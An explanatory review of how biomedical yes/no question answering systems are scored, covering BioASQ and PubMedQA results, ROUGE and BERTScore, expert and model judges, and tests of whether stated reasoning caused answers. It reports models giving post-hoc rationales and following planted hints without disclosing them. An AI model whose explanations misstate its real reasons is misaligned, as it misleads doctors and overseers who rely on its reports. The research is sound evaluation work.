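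BioASQ replaced accuracy with macro-F1 as its official measure for yes/no questions in its sixth edition, in 2018, according to *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025). The answers have since become more balanced in some batches. In the first batch of *Task 14b*, the 2026 edition, only 9 of the 17 answers were "yes", so an entry that always answered "yes" had an accuracy of 52.9% and a macro-F1 of 0.346.

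### Perfect scores on small batches

In 2024, the best macro-F1 scores in the four Phase B batches, where systems receive the experts' documents and snippets, were 1.000, 0.915, 1.000 and 0.957. OAQA, an open-source system that led early editions and now serves as the baseline, answered between 33% and 44% of the questions correctly, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

In 2025, several systems answered every yes/no question correctly in three of the four batches. In the second batch, 21 entries tied at 1.000. When systems had to search for the evidence themselves (Phase A+), only one entry correctly answered all 17 questions in that batch.

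Nentidis and colleagues report the following best scores for 2026. The last two columns come from Phase A, the search for documents and snippets.

| Batch | Yes/no questions | Macro-F1, experts' evidence | Macro-F1, system's own search | Documents (MAP) | Snippets (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.283 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.239 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.211 | 0.084 |
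| 4 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.231 | 0.106 |

The scores of 0.948 and 0.935 each correspond to a single wrong answer. With so few questions, a perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a system that is right 76% of the time would answer all 11 questions in the third batch correctly about once in 20 tries.

The top score is also the highest of many entries, since teams made 319 Phase B submissions in 2026, or about 80 per batch. If just 20 independent systems were each right 90% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of them would answer all 21 questions in the second batch correctly. Real entries are not independent, since many use the same language models, but the top score still overstates what a doctor could expect from any one system.

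### Right answers with few of the experts' passages

The document and snippet scores are much lower than the answer scores. MAP, or mean average precision, depends on how many of the experts' documents a system finds and how high it ranks them. If the experts chose three documents and the system returns two of them, in first and fourth place, the share of documents so far that are correct is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth. The average precision is then (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, and MAP is the mean of this value over all questions. The snippet score is an F1 based on the number of characters that the system's snippets share with the experts'.

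In BioASQ's *Task 14b*, the best entry found on average 41% of the experts' documents in the first batch and 34% in the second. For snippets, the best figures were 24% and 21%. The entry dictycite-max found 38% of the documents in the first batch and answered 16 of the 17 yes/no questions correctly.

In at least three cases, a system can correctly answer "yes" without using all the experts' passages. It may have found other passages that are just as good. It may have needed only one of the experts' abstracts, since one clear trial report can settle a yes/no question. Or the model may have answered from memory and post-rationalised its citations.

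Much of the gap arises because the experts' lists of relevant documents are incomplete when the preliminary scores come out. Experts used to look for every relevant document, but now they collect only enough to answer the question. After the competition, they assess what the systems submitted and add the relevant items to their lists.

The additions seem to be large. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3 documents for each of the 340 test questions and an average of 9.33 over all 5,729 questions to date. A year later, the average for the same questions was 10.74. If the older lists did not change, the 340 newer ones must have grown to about 27 documents each. In that case, the preliminary scores had counted many relevant documents as mistakes.

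Longer expert lists won't necessarily raise every score. BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* allow a system to return at most ten documents per question, so a perfect system could find only 37% of a list of 27. The 2024 search results, which apparently use the longer lists, fit this pattern. For one entry in BioASQ's *Task 12b*, 28% of the documents it returned were on the experts' lists, but it found only 13% of the documents on those lists.

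The 2026 scores are also preliminary. The average of the best document scores fell from 0.343 in 2025 to 0.241, and Nentidis and colleagues suggest that this is because new experts wrote 64% of the questions. (Their text gives 0.142 as the average top score, but that is the average over all entries.)

There is less evidence on how well models answer from memory. In the second batch of 2025, an entry whose name begins "Only uses GPT" answered 10 of 17 yes/no questions correctly without the experts' evidence, while 11 other entries each answered 16 correctly. The name suggests that the model worked without a search, but it is not a description of the method. The other entries may also have scored higher because their models had more built-in knowledge.

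Yes/no scores are also a poor way to detect a bad search. For questions that ask for a list, such as the genes linked to a disease, the best F1 in the third batch of 2026 was 0.518 with the experts' evidence and 0.326 without it. The best yes/no score was 1.000 in both cases. A system that misses half the relevant papers will leave items off a list, but it can still answer a yes/no question correctly.

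### PubMedQA scores

Accuracy on PubMedQA has risen little since 2022, although models have become much stronger. Codex, voting over 20 reasoning traces, reached 78.2% that year. The strongest 2026 model in *From Small to Large* reaches 81.6%, which is 408 of the 500 test questions and 17 more than Codex answered correctly.

This plateau probably comes more from the answer key than from the models. PubMedQA includes questions that would be too controversial for BioASQ, and even the annotator who could read the abstracts' conclusions matched only 90.4% of the final labels.

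With only 500 test questions, PubMedQA can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not two strong ones.

### Comparing a justification with a reference text

No one can look up whether a paragraph of explanation is right in the way they can for a "yes". The cheapest method is to compare it with a reference that an expert wrote, and three measures are common:

- ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines them.
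- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, combines the precision for sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of answers that are too short.
- BERTScore compares vectors. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and averages the similarities in both directions.

PubMedQA's reference for the statin question is the conclusion of Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract, "preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG". The table gives the scores of two possible answers, computed by exact word matching against this reference.

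| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoperative statin therapy seems not to reduce AF development after CABG | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Patients given statins before bypass surgery developed less atrial fibrillation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer with "not" contradicts the reference but scores high on all three metrics. The other answer agrees with the reference but scores zero because they share no words. Reducing words to their stems first makes "statins" match "statin" and "developed" match "development", but this only raises ROUGE-1 to 0.2.

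BERTScore would score the paraphrase much higher, since "bypass surgery" and "CABG" have similar vectors, but it would barely penalise the added "not". If the ten shared words matched almost perfectly and "not" had a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest match, precision would be 10.5/11 = 0.95, recall about 1, and the score 0.98. In practice, "not" also slightly shifts the vectors of the surrounding words, so the real score would be somewhat lower.

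BERTScore also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. In BioASQ's 2025 task on summarising clinical cases, the best English entry scored 0.870 and the best Spanish one 0.758. Nentidis and colleagues attribute the lower scores in other languages to using a multilingual model instead of one made for each language.

Overlap scores are fairer to paraphrases when each question has several references, because a good explanation is more likely to resemble one of them. Wang and colleagues describe the MedExQA dataset, which is used to compare each generated explanation with more than one expert explanation. However, an explanation that differs from a reference by a single "not" would still score well.

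### Marks from experts

BioASQ ranks ideal answers by its experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, on four criteria: readability, recall (whether the answer contains all the necessary information), precision (whether it leaves out irrelevant information), and repetition (whether it avoids saying the same thing twice). A higher rating is better on all four.

BioASQ also publishes ROUGE scores, with a warning that "good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores". These are five entries from the second batch of 2024:

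| Entry | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 | Readability | Recall | Precision | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-IW-3 | 0.308 | 0.326 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.71 |
| dmiip2024_3 | 0.169 | 0.191 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.62 |
| bioinfo-3 | 0.188 | 0.207 | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.76 | 4.29 |
| bioinfo-1 | 0.386 | 0.185 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| LLM4SciLit | 0.043 | 0.063 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 3.53 | 3.62 |

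ROUGE identifies the very weak entry at the bottom but is unreliable among better entries. The experts rated dmiip2024_3 about as highly as UR-IW-3, which had the highest ROUGE-2 F1 in the batch. They rated bioinfo-3 much lower than dmiip2024_3, even though bioinfo-3 had a higher F1. The entry bioinfo-1 had the highest ROUGE-2 recall but a low F1, which suggests long answers. The experts gave it a high mark for recall and lower marks for precision and repetition.

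Scores have risen since the first BioASQ competition. In its first batch, in 2013, the best entry scored between 3.71 and 4.27 on the four criteria. In the first batch of 2024, one of the best entries scored between 4.56 and 4.68. The comparison is rough because the questions and experts have changed. Top scores are now close to the maximum, and differences of a few hundredths between good entries probably mean nothing.

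Synergy's stricter test is whether an ideal answer is good enough to serve as a reference. In 2026, at least one system passed it for 73% of the questions, up from 47% in 2025. A doctor using only one system would get such answers less often, because these figures combine the successes of all the systems.

The marks are averages over all question types, so they don't measure how well systems justify yes/no answers specifically. The published tables also don't report how often a right answer and a good justification occur together. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and writes 80 good justifications, between 70 and 80 questions have both. Up to ten good justifications would then accompany wrong answers, and these are the most likely to mislead a doctor.

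None of the four marks directly measures whether the snippets support the answer. An ideal answer can be complete, concise and readable even if one of its sentences goes beyond the snippets. Wang and colleagues recommend that experts rate explanations for correctness, completeness and coherence, which at least scores correctness separately. TREC BioGen's assessors go further and check each citation against the sentence it is attached to.

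Expert marking is slow and expensive, and experts do not always agree. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), who base their advice on doctors' annotations of 300 real patient questions, note that consistent judgements are hard to get for answers several paragraphs long. BioASQ's ideal answers are only one paragraph long, which probably makes agreement easier.

### Language models as judges

Many recent studies use a language model to score justifications because it can score thousands in the time an expert needs for a few. The developer gives the model the question, the answer, a list of criteria, and often a reference or the sources, and asks for a score or a label. Unlike ROUGE, a capable model should detect the "not" in the statin example.

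A model judge's marks can differ sharply from overlap scores. In the English part of BioASQ's 2026 task on clinical case summaries, ixa-sum beat NLP4Health on ROUGE-1 (0.44 to 0.38) and narrowly on BERTScore (0.88 to 0.87), but the judge, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, gave NLP4Health higher marks for completeness (0.94 to 0.83) and factual consistency (0.76 to 0.73). Nentidis and colleagues rank the teams by BERTScore. Without expert marks for the same summaries, it is unclear which order is right.

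The same judge gave the leading entries almost identical marks for fluency, between 0.68 and 0.71 in all 14 languages with submissions. Its marks for completeness ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. It seems more likely that the judge could not tell good prose from mediocre prose than that every team wrote equally fluent Greek, Dutch and Romanian.

Model judges can score too leniently, as Llama 3.3 did with the citations in TREC BioGen. SourceCheckup's judge did better, agreeing with doctors 88% of the time, but a raw agreement rate can hide the most important errors.

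Suppose experts check 100 statements and find that the sources support 85 of them. A model judge accepts 95, made up of 83 of the supported statements and 12 of the 15 unsupported ones. It agrees with the experts on 86 statements, although it caught only three of the 15 that a doctor would need a warning about. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. Here chance alone would give 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815, so

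> κ = (0.86 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.24 is poor.

Developers can correct for a generous judge if experts label a sample. Let *a* be the share of unsupported statements that the judge accepts and *b* the share of supported ones. The true share of supported statements is then

> (share accepted − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

In the example, *a* is 12/15 = 0.80 and *b* is 83/85 = 0.976. If the judge accepts 95% of the statements in a much larger test, the estimated share of supported statements is 0.15/0.176, or 85%. If the judge had accepted 11 of the 15 unsupported statements instead of 12, the same 95% would give an estimate of 89%, so a sample of 100 is too small for a judge this lenient. The correction also doesn't show which of the accepted statements lack support.

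## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers test whether the stated reasons produced the answer by changing the model's input, asking the question again and comparing the answers, because reading the justification can't show this.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the statin question and gives as its reason that atrial fibrillation (AF) occurred in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others. A tester can delete those figures from the abstract and see whether the answer changes, or keep only those figures and see whether the model still answers "yes". The tester can also add a misleading hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is no", and see whether the model follows it and whether the justification mentions it.

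These tests also work on systems that write the rationale after the answer, as Reason2Decide does, because the evidence in the rationale may still have produced the answer.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned the two deletion tests into measures for extracts. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each correct answer. One, BoolQ, has yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Another, Evidence Inference, has full reports of randomised trials, from which the model must decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference.

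Let *x* be the full text, *r* the extract that the system gives as its reason, and *P*(yes | *x*) the probability that the model assigns to "yes" after reading *x*. If the model's answer is "yes", the measures are:

> comprehensiveness = *P*(yes | *x*) − *P*(yes | *x* without *r*)
>
> sufficiency = *P*(yes | *x*) − *P*(yes | *r* alone)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 after reading the whole statin abstract, 0.60 without the results sentence, and 0.85 from the results sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, because they mean that the probability fell without the results sentence and stayed nearly the same with that sentence alone.

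Some methods score the importance of every word instead of choosing an extract. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by deleting the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. They also score words at random for comparison.

On Evidence Inference, one method chose words using the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes as the network combines them. Its choices agreed with the human marks far better than any other method's (0.506 on a scale up to 1, against 0.016 for the next best). But its comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the chosen words are removed, was −0.002, about the same as for random words (−0.001). The extracts were therefore plausible, but the model did not seem to depend on them. The model was also poor at the task (macro-F1 of 0.429) and may not have depended much on any part of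 the reports.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to systems that first extract text and then classify from that text alone. They consider such systems faithful by design.

Developers can inflate both measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a program that detects when text is missing from the input and adjusts the model's confidence only in those cases. On Evidence Inference, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for the attention method and from 0.05 to 0.65 even for randomly chosen words, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. An ordinary model may also react to the gap itself, because it rarely saw texts with gaps during training.

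### Six models and 150 exam questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) applied a simpler deletion test to medicine. They gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a patient's case and five options. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model wrote out its reasoning, listed the clinical concepts behind its answer and picked an option.

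Bolla and colleagues then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) the answer to the full question and *A*(*q* without *c*) the answer after removing concept *c*, then:

> causal faithfulness score = (number of concepts *c* in *C* for which *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)) / (number of concepts in *C*)

Their worked example is about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The mother had taken lithium early in pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what doctors would most likely find on evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. It cited five concepts:

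| Concept removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | changed |
| Maternal substance use | unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | changed |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the two concepts that made no difference post-hoc rationalisations.

Over all 900 pairs of model and question, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense, or fewer than 1.2 out of five. Correct answers had an average score of 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398. Correct answers scored lower for all six models, although the gap for OpenBioLLM was small enough to be chance. Models that answered more consistently over ten repeats also had lower scores (rank correlation −0.466).

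Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then explain it in plausible clinical language. If so, accuracy and consistency are poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer.

### What else could explain the scores

A model may change its answer at random. The paper describes no control that repeats the unchanged question and counts changed answers in the same way, but its other experiments give a rough idea of how often this happens. In one, each model answered each question ten times. In another, GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions without changing their medical content.

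| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Repeats that differed from the usual answer | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had given as a reason. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the cited concepts mattered. MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers more than twice as often after removal as after rewording, so their scores are stronger evidence.

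The worked example has this problem too. One of three rewordings of the newborn question also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. Two of the three concepts that counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what Bolla and colleagues removed.

Random changes would also help explain why wrong answers had higher scores. A model is more likely to be uncertain when it gets a question wrong, and an uncertain model changes its answer more often whatever the tester removes.

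Redundant evidence can have the opposite effect and make a model look less faithful than it is. If either of two findings is enough to support the answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, even if the model used both. The newborn's jaw and palate abnormalities and heart defect are all typical signs of DiGeorge syndrome. GPT-4o-mini may have used the facial signs as well as the heart defect, but needed only the heart defect.

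Suppose a model answers "yes" when its probability *p* of "yes" is above 0.5. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), start at −1, and each of three findings adds 2 on an easy question or 0.45 on a hard one.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(yes) with all three findings | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| *P*(yes) with any one removed | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| *P*(yes) with all three removed | 0.27 | 0.27 |
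| Causal faithfulness score | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The model combines the findings in the same way for both questions and relies on each finding more for the easy one. Yet the causal faithfulness score is 0 for the easy question and 1 for the hard one. Comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing all three findings together, is higher for the easy question.

The real scores fit this pattern. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions, which most of the models answered correctly, and 0.382 on hard ones. Symptoms had the lowest score of any type of concept (19.2%, against 31.8% for anatomy), perhaps because a case often lists several symptoms that point to the same disease. But shortcuts would also produce low scores on easy questions. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could remove all the cited concepts at once. If the answer then changed, the model probably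 used them, and if it did not, the answer came from something the model had not cited. Bolla and colleagues list removing several concepts together as future work and acknowledge that their score can err in both directions.

They found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited between them were common to both. This low overlap is also less striking than it looks, because when the same model was asked the same question twice, only 3% to 13% of the concepts it cited appeared in both answers. Much of the difference is probably wording, such as "cleft palate" in one list and "dysmorphic features" in the other.

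Other measures show the opposite relationship between correctness and faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 1,183 reasoning traces from four models. The experts judged 23% of the traces unfaithful when the answer was correct and 52% when it was wrong. However, they judged by reading the traces for signs such as skipped steps, so their labels partly measure the quality of the reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on steps that should not matter to it, and reports that this dependence rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer. In Bolla and colleagues' data, by contrast, the steadiest answers looked the least faithful.

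### One reasoning step in ten

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from the same exam dataset. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. They replaced one quoted passage at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if redacting its quotation changed the answer.

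Only about 10% of the steps were causal, with little difference between the models. Afolabi and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound, because removing one step at a time can miss a step's effect when another step supports the same answer. The test also removes text from the question and does not change the reasoning, so it shows whether the answer depends on the quoted passage, but not whether the model reasoned from the passage as the step describes.

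They also calculated two rates:

> damage = share of removals that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, among questions first answered correctly
>
> rescue = share of removals that turned a wrong answer into a correct one, among questions first answered wrongly

Rescue was higher than damage for all three models, by 28 points for ChatGPT (95% interval 2 to 54), 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. The intervals for Gemini and Claude included zero. Afolabi and colleagues infer that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, which suggests that many of the stated reasons were not the real ones.

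The inference is weak, because ChatGPT got only eight of the 100 questions wrong at first. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points when passages were missing. Combined with the 28-point gap between the damage and rescue rates, that drop implies that removal spoiled a correct answer roughly 5% of the time and repaired a wrong one roughly 33% of the time. If every question had five steps, about 23 removals would have spoiled a correct answer and about 13 would have repaired a wrong one. Removal therefore hurt more often than it helped, and the higher rescue rate may only mean that the model was unsure about those eight questions.

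### Planting a hint

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in about half the cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

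A doctor wouldn't type an instruction to choose option B, but might well ask, "Statins prevent AF after bypass surgery, don't they?" If the answer is "yes", the doctor can't see whether the wording or the evidence produced it.

Among cases where the hint changed the answer, the standard score is the share in which the model's text acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured this share for 12 reasoning models with public weights, using six kinds of hint on 498 questions. It ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The scoring is uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

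A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A system that shows doctors only the final answer would therefore usually hide the hint's influence, even when the trace discloses it.

### Whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

Results like these are part of the case in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that a trace is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it, and set four conditions for a faithful one:

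- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated steps and not from some other cause.
- Completeness: the trace discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps follow correct standards of reasoning.

They concede that the last is not strict, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Their argument draws on the fact that a language model processes information along many paths at once, while a trace is a single sequence of statements. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it used a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size alongside ordinary addition. When asked how it got the result, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Models also have redundant paths, so when one fails, another can produce the same answer. Barez and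 colleagues count a step as failing causal relevance if the model can do without it. For a doctor, an invented reason seems much more worrying than a real one that wasn't strictly needed, but a test that deletes one step at a time can't distinguish them.

They also used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by how much each relied on it. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument depended on the traces being faithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers, which they also checked by hand.

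In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that the hint test mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A trace condenses a complicated process into a few sentences, so it can omit the hint and still describe steps that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on general-knowledge and science questions, including a set with yes/no answers, and then repeated part of the work on two larger models. At least 80% of the small models' traces were unfaithful by the hint test. But replacing those same traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the model was using the trace in those cases.

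They also had each model answer every question 128 times. If *n* of these answers followed the hint and *c* of their traces mentioned it, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions it is

> 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this reached nearly 0.9 for one model with 16 traces, and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With subtler hints it hardly rose. The measure is generous, however. If only 10 of 128 traces mention the hint, it gives 75% for 16 traces, but a doctor normally reads one.

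Their strongest evidence separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Suppose the hint favours "no". They compare three probabilities:

1. With no hint and the original trace, the probability of "no" is, say, 0.10.
2. With the hint added but the original trace kept, it is 0.25. The direct effect is 0.15.
3. With no hint, but with the trace that the model wrote when it saw the hint, it is 0.60. The indirect effect is 0.50.

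With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, so the traces transmitted part of the hint's influence even though none of the traces in this analysis mentioned it.

This is a good reply to the claim that traces are mere decoration, but it doesn't make them adequate justifications. In the example, the trace might list the statin study's weaknesses and conclude "no". Every sentence could be true and could have moved the model towards "no", even if the model listed weaknesses rather than strengths because of the professor. The trace would omit the professor's influence, which a doctor would want to know about more than anything the trace included. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but still consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous.

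Changing a model's internal values gives a more precise test. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models chains of invented facts to follow, so the models could not answer from memory. Each time a model stated a step, they replaced its internal values at that point with values from a run in which the step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to one predictable alternative. The larger model's answer changed this way in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they replaced values at a random position.

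Editing the step's text instead changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. This test therefore overstated the step's causal role by 11.4 points on matched items and by 20.2 points on the shortest chains. A model that sees an edited step may simply follow the new text.

The steps were far more necessary here than in the medical studies. One likely reason is that each link in an invented chain is the only route to the next, while an exam case offers several clues and the model may already know the disease. Barez and colleagues likewise expect traces to matter more on tasks that a model can't do without them. PubMedQA questions are probably not such tasks, since reasoning before answering made little difference to the accuracy of models that Le and colleagues fine-tuned on that dataset.

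### When the only answers are "yes" and "no"

Most of the medical tests used multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random after losing essential evidence will change its answer four times in five when there are five options, but only half the time when there are two. Even if every finding it cited were essential, it would score about 0.8 on the five-option exam questions and 0.5 on yes/no questions.

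Without evidence, models rarely guess "yes" and "no" equally often. Suppose a model guesses "yes" 90% of the time. Deleting an essential finding would then change 10% of its "yes" answers and 90% of its "no" answers. Its reasons for "no" would seem faithful and its reasons for "yes" invented, although it used the evidence equally in both cases. Testers should therefore report results for "yes" and "no" answers separately. They can also compare probabilities, as *ERASER* does, because a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60 shows that the evidence mattered even though the answer is still "yes". Allowing the model to reply that the text doesn't settle the question would also help.

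Having only two answers also makes it easier to predict how an answer should change. If a tester reverses the result behind a "yes", the answer should become "no", whereas a changed finding in a multiple-choice exam question could point to any of the other options.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this idea to a decision with two outcomes, whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The system states its decision and the conditions that decided it. If a patient is ineligible because the trial only takes stage IV cancer, changing the record to stage IV should make the patient eligible. For *n* cases with a decision *d* before the change and *d*′ after it:

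> flip rate = (number of cases where *d* ≠ *d*′) / *n*

The system's flip rate is 1 by design because a logic program makes the decision from formal rules. This guarantee covers only the formal version of the case, and the language model that translates the patient's record into that version can still make mistakes.

### Reversing the result in an abstract

Very few tests of biomedical yes/no question answering seem to change the evidence and check both the answer and its justification. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found only one clinical study that removed stated reasons to see whether the answer changed, and that study used multiple-choice questions. Their review was not exhaustive and did not include Bolla and colleagues' study, which also used multiple choice. SemEval's 2024 competition altered statements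 about trial reports but checked only the label.

PubMedQA would suit such a test, because each question comes with an abstract whose results determine the answer. For the statin question, it could work like this:

1. Ask the original question several times and record how often the answer varies.
2. Reverse the result everywhere in the abstract. AF now occurs in 33% of the statin group and 16% of the others, "significantly lower" becomes "significantly higher", and the odds ratio of 0.327 (0.107 to 0.998) becomes 3.06 (1.002 to 9.35). The correct answer is now "no".
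3. Ask the model to answer according to this abstract and to explain why.
4. Compare both the answer and the rationale with the originals.

| Answer | Rationale | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| changes to "no" | reports the reversed result | both follow the abstract |
| stays "yes" | reports the reversed result | the answer comes from elsewhere, and a reader can spot the contradiction |
| stays "yes" | reports that AF was lower with statins | the model is relying on memory or misreading, and a reader of the answer alone can't tell |
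| changes to "no" | reports that AF was lower with statins | the rationale does not describe what changed the answer |

The third outcome is the most dangerous because everything the doctor sees is consistent. The tester should also subtract the changes that occur by chance. If 80 of 100 answers flip after the reversal, but 10 of 100 change even when the input stays the same, the abstract accounts for only about 70 of the flips.

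An edit that leaves the old odds ratio beside the new percentages would make the abstract contradict itself, and the test would measure how the model handles contradictions. For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which alters medical questions to test reasoning traces, two clinicians independently labelled the altered versions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has the model make the smallest realistic change that should produce a given new answer. For a heparin dose, one model changed 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units to 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 units, and its answer changed to match. Having the model write its own test saves work, but the model may make the changed question too easy.

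Another way to test the role of memory is to change the drug's name. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) uses questions and trials from Polzak and colleagues' dataset, and replaces the treatment with an invented word, another medical treatment, a non-medical item or a toxic substance. If a made-up name replaced "statin" throughout an abstract, the answer should stay "yes" because the figures are the same. A model that switched to "maybe" had probably been relying partly on information about statins from its training.

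Reversing the whole result can't show which part of it the model used. Testing a rationale that attributes the answer to the percentages requires changing the percentages and the odds ratio separately, even though each altered abstract will then contradict itself. If the answer changes with the odds ratio but not with the percentages, the rationale is wrong about which figures the model used.

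## How justifications affect the people who read them

A justification can do harm even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a surgeon has read Zheng and colleagues' trial and believes that statins do not prevent atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. The surgeon asks a question answering system whether they do, and it answers "yes", explains that statins reduce inflammation, and cites Sakamoto and colleagues' hospital study. If this justification persuades the surgeon to switch to "yes", it has done harm.

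Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as the surgeon did. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the system did not mention it. A surgeon who had never heard of the trial, and did not search for trials because the answer seemed complete, would make an error of omission. Justifications can do little to prevent errors of omission, because they present only what the system found.

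A useful justification makes right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to reject. Two rates measure this, and both count only cases where the reader and the system disagree at first:

> relative AI reliance = share of cases in which the reader switches to the system's answer, when the reader was wrong and the system right
>
> relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the reader keeps their own answer, when the reader was right and the system wrong

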